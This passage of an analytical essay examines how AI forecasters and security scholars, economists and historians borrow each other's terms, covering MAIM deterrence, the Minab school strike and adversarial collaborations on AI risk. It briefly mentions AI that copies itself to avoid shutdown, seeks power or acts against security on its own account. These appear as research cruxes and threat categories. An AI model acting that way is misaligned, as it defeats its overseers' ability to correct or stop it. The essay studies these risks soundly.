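But the strategists were Cohn's hosts, whereas security scholars are now the ones learning another group's terms. They have their own journals, university posts and contacts in defence ministries, so they risk less by sounding ignorant than a visiting college teacher did. They also have Cohn's warning, and Larkin (2025) describes in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* how it shaped her own career in security research.

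Nuclear strategists said "collateral damage" when they meant dead civilians, but "doom" is not a euphemism. In AI forecasting, dramatic words that make smaller harms seem unimportant are a greater danger than bland words that hide a catastrophe. Still, p(doom) turns billions of deaths into a number that people can compare casually. Cohn could compare the strategists' abstractions with what survivors of Hiroshima had seen, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so it is harder to tell when a discussion of one has lost touch with reality.

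### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known attempt to join the two vocabularies is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the company Scale AI. It proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could still destroy the other after being attacked first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

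1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way to make their nuclear forces useless.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, which could turn an advantage of a few months into an overwhelming one.
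4. Rivals could interrupt this research. It needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
5. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, beginning with covert interference and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.
6. A state that expected this would not try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

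Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and they propose making this less chaotic. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, respond in gradual steps, and let inspectors or technical devices verify what data centres were doing. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible.

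### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of the research organisation RAND, pointed out that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rivals sabotage it. Let V be the value to a state of finishing the project, p the chance that rivals stop it, and C whatever the state loses from sabotage besides the project itself. If giving up is worth nothing, then racing is worth

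(1 − p)V − pC

When C is zero, racing is better than giving up unless sabotage is certain to succeed. With V = 100 and p = 0.9, for example, racing is worth 10. To deter the state, C would have to be above 11, or above 111 if V were 1,000. This is a problem for MAIM because a government that accepts the first step of the argument will put a very high value on getting superintelligence, and so will be harder to deter.

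Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked, and that continuing despite warnings would reveal its intentions to everyone. They add that even if MAIM didn't prevent superintelligence, it could be useful by slowing a bid for dominance or making the riskiest methods less attractive. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the word "deterrence" suggests.

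The threat also has to be believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders can dispute that so many targets matter, since a cyberattack on one training run might be enough for a while. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, and relying on them would be dangerously unstable. This helps explain why MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable.

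### Knowing when to strike

Under MAIM, a government also has to know when its rival has gone too far. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and leave no visible sign. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 that had cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Work on AI is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond. Spying could make things worse, since an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal it as well.

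A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack because of an imaginary one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival is making such a bid this year. An intelligence agency would report a bid 90% of the time if there were one, and 5% of the time if there were not. Because a report is 18 times as likely when the bid is real, it raises the probability of a bid from 1% to about 15%. If the starting probability had been 30%, the same report would raise it to about 89%. People who already expect an AI race will therefore find the evidence for one more convincing.

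Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a useful threshold, and that most projections allow months or years between crossing it and reaching superintelligence. Recent events suggest that even this threshold would be hard to detect. METR had Anthropic's internal data, but its estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up still depended heavily on its assumptions. A foreign intelligence agency would probably have less information.

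They also deny that deterrence requires a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This view has some support among security scholars. Mueller writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, that a precise "redline" lets an opponent safely go right up to it. But a cyberattack that blacks out a city is obvious once it has happened, whereas under MAIM governments would have to act on signs of something that had not happened yet.

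Mazarr and colleagues feared the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, which would reduce them through communication and inspections. They are right that rivals would fear each other's AI without MAIM, but a public doctrine of sabotage could make that fear worse, especially if governments adopted the threats long before they agreed on the inspections.

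Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers intelligence, keeps up in AI and makes its society more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to make AI facilities better able to survive an attack, nearly the opposite of keeping them vulnerable. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through what he calls "a thousand incremental steps". If automated research speeds up as sharply as the AI Futures Project now expects, promises and resilience may not calm a government that thinks it is about to lose.

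### What happened to "deterrence"

AI forecasters have taken many terms from security studies, including "deterrence", "nonproliferation", "arms race", "escalation ladder" and "verification". Hendrycks presented the MAIM paper on LessWrong as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), with extra commentary for readers there.

"Deterrence" has changed meaning in the move from nuclear strategy to AI. Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, and peace depends on neither being able to disarm the other by striking first. MAIM instead has each side threaten to strike first. Mazarr says this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the structure is different and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has looked less reassuring since the United States and Israel went to war with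 Iran in February 2026.

The term "nonproliferation" has the same problem. In nuclear policy, it relies on inspectors who can, much of the time, tell a power station from a bomb programme. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so checking compliance with an agreement would expose a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, perhaps by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks.

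Here the people whose terms were borrowed could object to how others used them. Arnold's criticism and Hendrycks and Khoja's reply both appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also contributed *Refining MAIM*, which examines what MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence, above all a level of AI progress that states could both detect and stop. This was much closer to a real exchange than forecasters' use of historians' population estimates.

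### Planning for a surprise

AI forecasting mainly gives security scholars specific surprises to prepare for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of the profession. A country with such a model might suddenly be able to find and exploit weaknesses in everyone else's computers. Officials can plan for that without knowing when it would happen or assigning it a probability.

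Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, both of RAND, had set out the five problems in a paper that February. AGI might

- give the first country to develop it a decisive new weapon;
- shift the balance of power more broadly, for example through economic growth;
- help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction;
- produce artificial agents that threaten security on their own account;
- make relations between states less stable.

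The list is useful because a solution to one problem can make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a talk that the research company NSI (2025) summarised. A single figure for p(doom) would hide these conflicts. For example, a government that hurries to build a new weapon before its rival may frighten the rival into attacking. Publishing a model's design might reassure other countries but also help terrorists.

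RAND has turned such ideas into exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes some in which participants face an AI crisis and have to advise a simulated National Security Advisor. Governments have run crisis exercises for decades, so the method did not come from AI forecasters. The forecasters contributed the content, including the fourth problem on the list. Theories of international security are mostly about states and armed groups, and barely cover machines with aims of their own.

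Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans of American presidents. Cohn heard similar worst-case reasoning from strategists, who said that because they could not know Soviet intentions, they had to plan as if the Soviet Union would use every weapon it had. She warned that people who ask only what an enemy can do soon come to believe that the enemy intends to do it. Whether that matters for AI depends on the plan. Preparing hospitals and power companies for an AI-assisted cyberattack costs fairly little if the attack never comes, but bombing a data centre because of a worst-case assumption could start a war.

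### Where does the race end?

Calling AI development a "race" suggests that there is a finish line, that the competitors want to reach the same one, and that coming second is much worse than coming first. Many security scholars doubt all three assumptions. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI has no clear endpoint, unlike building a nuclear weapon or landing on the moon. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) would replace the sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to put AI to good use. Jeffrey Ding's history of electricity and machinery would suggest a similar approach.

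The competitors may not agree that they are racing. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials find that they expect gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be happy to let American companies get to AGI first, then copy them. A government that wrongly assumes its rival is racing could take risks to beat it.

Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about who has what, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Part of this disagreement may be about definitions. The editors did not ask contributors to use the same definition of "AGI", and James Fearon, a political scientist,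 uses it for anything from today's language models to superintelligence. As a boundary object, the term allowed the contributors to write about a common subject, but it also makes it hard to tell when they are contradicting each other.

The belief that reaching superintelligence first matters so much usually rests on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made this idea popular among rationalists. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the advantage would depend on the gap between countries. Getting to superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme.

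Fearon argues that even a large gap would not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack makes it very hard to invade. AI would remove that protection only if it made possible a perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37%. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the defender could add decoys, hide bombs at sea or smuggle them into the attacker's cities.

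Forecasters can always reply that a superintelligence would find an answer to each of these. Fearon compares this reply to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, and racing for such power would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. Unless AI can do that, he has shifted the burden of proof to forecasters who speak of decisive advantage, and they should explain how a country would get one.

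His argument offers little comfort to countries without nuclear weapons, however, and he says he has no considered views on Mitre and Predd's fourth problem, an AI that acts on its own. He also concedes that leaders may panic over an advantage that does not exist. Mueller's essay centres on this danger, since whether a state launches a preventive attack depends on what its leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" could therefore do harm in a crisis even if no such advantage exists.

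Fearon uses some of the forecasters' vocabulary, writing that "shorter timelines" might be more destabilising, but his argument rests on second strikes and bargaining under nuclear risk. By the language test, security studies has kept its own terms. AI safety donors helped to pay for this criticism. RAND's programme on AGI, which commissioned the essays jointly with the University of Pennsylvania, lists Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn among its supporters, and says that donors have no influence over its findings. Their money may well have influenced the choice of subject, but Fearon still rejected one of the ideas that made the subject seem urgent.

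### A school in Minab

Armies already use AI that is nowhere near superintelligence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

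Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need to know how old the information about the building was, who checked it, and whether that person had the time and authority to say no. Lawyers and military historians have asked such questions about earlier bombings, and the terms "takeoff", "race" and "decisive strategic advantage" do not help answer them.

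The same is true of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. A rule about when a soldier must approve an attack could matter a great deal to civilians without affecting who reaches superintelligence first.

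According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, during the Cold War, set limits on acceptable risk that people still use to judge defence technology, but governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. A scholar who thinks mostly about extinction may not ask what error rate is acceptable in a targeting system.

This does not prove that talk of superintelligence has held back work on present-day weapons. The talks in Geneva were slow largely because governments disagreed: Russia resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a nonbinding agreement. Excitement about distant dangers can still distort priorities. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so worried about AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats.

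Scholars can also study present and future risks together, because some of the causes are the same. Brundage believes that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that complex technological systems will sometimes fail however careful people are. Jackson argues that countries that prepare for such failures will gain more from AI in the long run. An honest account of the Minab strike might show how well people supervise a system that works much faster than they do. AI companies also need to know this before they let AI run their research.

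The remedies overlap less than the causes. For example, inspectors could confirm that no data centre was training a superintelligence and still not know whether anyone had checked whether a building on a target list was a school.

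## What makes exchange between the disciplines more equal?

An outsider who wants to criticise an AI forecast has to understand it, and the forecasters have to understand the criticism. People fluent in both sides' languages can help. The sociologist Harry Collins tested how far such fluency can go by trying to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist.

### Passing as a physicist

In the earlier of two tests described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins, who is a sociologist, and to a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, without names, and tried to identify the sociologist's. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

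For a repeat in 2015, a physicist at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, and more people answered them. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average scores from two groups of markers.

| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from social scientists without special knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
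| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins did much better than the astronomers and astrophysicists, even though they worked in the same department as the specialists, so general training in physics was a poor substitute for years of conversation. The social scientists in the last column gave everyone similar marks. A minister who hears two confident people discuss takeoff may be no better than they were at telling which speaker understands AI.

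However, only a few people took part, and not many scholars could do what Collins did. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including other sociologists. His fluency faded once he saw less of them. One question in 2015 was about the advantages of building a detector underground, and Collins thought the physicists had answered it wrongly. He remembered the main advantage as escaping small changes in gravity caused by moving air, but the physicists had since found that effect to be minor and were more worried about ripples in the ground.

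Collins found it even harder to keep track of whom the physicists trusted. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had lost credibility over earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper that seemed to support them. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, nobody else had read it. An economist new to AI forecasting could similarly spend months refuting a forecast that no forecaster believes.

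### Who learns whose language?

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) point out in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that peer reviewers, review committees and interdisciplinary projects all depend on this kind of fluency. In the imitation game, Collins did all the learning, and no physicist had to pass as a sociologist. This one-sided learning makes sense when a sociologist is studying physicists, but less so when two groups are supposed to be partners.

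Economists and AI forecasters have learned from each other. When security scholars corrected forecasters' use of "deterrence", the forecasters at least replied. Historians and forecasters have much less contact.

Nobody seems to have run an imitation game between AI forecasters and another discipline, though it probably wouldn't cost much. Economists could try to answer questions as forecasters would, and forecasters as economists would, with each group judging the other's answers. If economists passed as forecasters far more often than forecasters passed as economists, that would be good evidence that economists had done most of the learning.

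### Longino's conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, explains why a community of researchers needs critics from outside. Data alone never settle which theory is right, because people need further assumptions to connect data to theories. If a hormone and a behaviour occur together, only someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such behaviour will have evidence that one causes the other. Similarly, rising benchmark scores are evidence of coming economic upheaval only for someone who assumes that firms will soon use what the models can do. Researchers who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it.

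Longino proposes four conditions for effective criticism:

- Critics have suitable places to present their objections.
- The community responds to criticism and changes in response.
- Everyone can appeal to public standards, and can also criticise those standards.
- Participants have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority.

Equality has to be limited because some people know more than others. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, discusses Longino's theory alongside the case of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who drew attention to a few researchers who rejected the accepted view that HIV causes AIDS. Giving their view equal weight could have had disastrous effects on treatment.

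Knowledge also matters in AI forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. An economist should therefore probably defer somewhat to AI experts about how quickly models will improve. But those experts may know no more than the economist about how quickly hospitals will use the models.

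Longino does not require the two sides to agree. A community that discovers that one of its assumptions has little support may keep it, but should be less confident in it. An exchange can therefore be fair and useful even if few people change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" on AI risk, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The institute's 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 participants who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants, who were all experts in the subject. Nine of the sceptics were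 superforecasters and two were experts.

For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
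| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Many participants said the arguments were not the reason for their small changes in view. The two groups nearly agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

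The participants also looked for cruxes that events before 2030 could settle. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The concerned group cared most about questions of alignment, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI being caught seeking power.

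These results are evidence against the idea that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they use different words. Both groups used probabilities, cruxes and the same definition of catastrophe, yet one group's median was still more than 150 times the other's at the end. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on their Effective Altruism Forum post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

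Nobody in the project tried a different vocabulary, so its results can't show whether one would have brought the groups closer. The groups look much closer on severe harm over a thousand years (the last row of the table) than on existential catastrophe by 2100, which suggests that the choice of question matters a great deal. The two questions differ in both outcome and period, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

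By Longino's conditions, the project gave critics a good place to object and clear standards for answering. But everyone had to state a probability, so a historian who thought no probability could honestly be given could hardly have taken part. The small change in forecasts doesn't by itself show that the participants ignored criticism. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on such projects and asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

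The Forecasting Research Institute's later work has not ended the disagreement. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) still describes forecasts of AI catastrophe as varying "wildly". It contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with an expert estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Most of the 2023 project's questions will not have answers until 2030.

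### Common ground

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop that included people who had written *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor revised until they were satisfied it represented their views.

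Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists 11 points on which its six writers agreed. They thought AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They thought AI might match expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that an intelligence explosion inside a secretive company would be dangerous.

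The two sides did not settle whether a company could build strong AGI in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require experience in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The two sides also did not agree on how much benchmark scores reveal about real work, or whether people could control a superhuman AI without first aligning it.

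One of the 11 agreements may not have lasted. All six thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely". A year later, the AI Futures Project thought AI of roughly this kind might well arrive before 2028.

The statement mixes terms from several fields. "Alignment", "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" are the forecasters' terms, while "diffusion" and "general-purpose technology" come from economics and economic history. "Construct validity", which Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks lack, comes from psychology and means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. But the statement uses "strong AGI" to divide the normal future from the abnormal one, so its most important boundary is a level of AI capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the term but not all of the thinking behind it, since they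 regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings.

The joint statement is much closer to Longino's conditions than a survey with fixed questions, because both sides could rewrite the text and had also criticised each other publicly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground is hard to find and warn that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. However, none of the six people who wrote the joint statement is a professional economist or historian. Readers therefore see how computer scientists and forecasters use ideas from those fields, but not whether an economist or historian would accept the result.

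### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. It places many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, in the group that takes only the potential seriously. Others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

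Medicine is one of the examples Kapoor and colleagues give. An enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. They think the conversation usually stops there, when the next question should be whether anyone can speed up trials and still keep patients safe. Answering it would require people who understand AI and people who understand drug regulation.

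Judged by their language, Narayanan and Kapoor have taken up the forecasters' question but kept their own terms for answering it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute had already called electricity and the internet "transformative", so calling AI transformative is not a concession to the forecasters. But they had written little about recursive self-improvement, because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. Measuring progress towards such self-improvement is now the first item on their research agenda. They plan to test AI on long, open-ended research projects, whereas most existing tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check.

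The chart still describes the debate from one side. Calling the opposing view "technological determinism" makes it sound naive, and many forecasters would reply that they have considered bottlenecks and expect AI to overcome them. A scholar of inequality might instead chart who owns AI against who bears its risks.

### Writing questions together

Forecasters could give people in other disciplines more influence by letting them write some of the questions. Karger and colleagues' survey of economists is a partial test of this, since academic economists helped design it. Karger and colleagues also let respondents explain themselves in their own terms by asking for written reasons, and promised $500 to each of the ten experts who gave the best ones. The results contradicted Cunningham's earlier claim that forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. There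 seems to be no comparable survey designed with historians.

Questions that both sides have to approve can be poor ones. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that searching for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises, and the tests may then concern something peripheral to the theories. The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study also cared about different cruxes, so a list acceptable to both might have left out the best questions for each.

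A better arrangement, though untested, would let each discipline write a share of the questions and have everyone answer all of them. Historians might ask which professions will have gained legal protection from AI by 2030, and security scholars whether two governments will have agreed to inspect each other's data centres. Respondents should also be able to reject a question and say why. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that panellists had to choose among three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, which is a poor fit for anyone who expects something else.

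Asking extra questions is also becoming cheap. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. A historian can therefore get a forecast without persuading a tournament organiser that the question is interesting. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges, and many questions that historians and economists care about are conditional.

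### Definitions and funding

Forecasters could also publish their main terms with equivalents from other fields, and say what each translation leaves out. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* goes further by proposing to replace the single probability with two measures, "Belief" and "Plausibility". Suppose a die has a star on one side, may have stars on three others, and has none on the remaining two. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, which also counts the three sides that may have one.

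A security scholar could then give an AI catastrophe a low Belief and a high Plausibility, meaning that little evidence points to a catastrophe but little rules it out. A single p(doom) of 20% does not distinguish that position from confidence that the risk is exactly one in five. Officials may still prefer one number, and it is not yet clear whether forecasters would use two.

Money affects who has time to learn another field's language. A funder could pay economists and historians to study AI without requiring them to use timelines or p(doom), and include economists and historians among the judges. It could also pay forecasters to spend a year in a history department. Neither proposal has a track record in AI forecasting. Collins's experience suggests that a single visit would not be enough, because fluency fades when contact stops.

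### Is there enough time?

All this takes effort that people could spend on forecasting. Collins needed years to become fluent, and even eight weeks of organised argument barely changed anyone's forecast. A common vocabulary also helps researchers build on earlier work. If every survey defined advanced AI in a different discipline's terms, nobody could tell whether forecasts had changed between 2022 and 2026. This is a good reason to keep shared definitions for things people measure repeatedly, such as METR's time horizon, but a weaker reason to keep words like "doom", which people often use to mean different things.

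*Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest argument from lack of time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, but scientists took perhaps another eighty years to reach something like a consensus. Cotra fears that waiting so long for agreement about AI could get people killed. Researchers already have trouble keeping up with AI. When Cotra's colleagues at METR tried to repeat their trial of AI coding tools, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI.

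Yet Cotra would keep the slow standards of science, because looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI policy. Rapid progress also gives researchers more to test and lets people who disagree see sooner whose predictions come true. AI may speed up the exchange itself. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe using AI in a dispute between psychologists.

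The shortage of time is the strongest objection to plans that need years of training, but it matters less for small changes to forecasts that will be made anyway. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute could include a few questions from historians and security scholars in one of its monthly surveys and compare the answers with those to its own questions.
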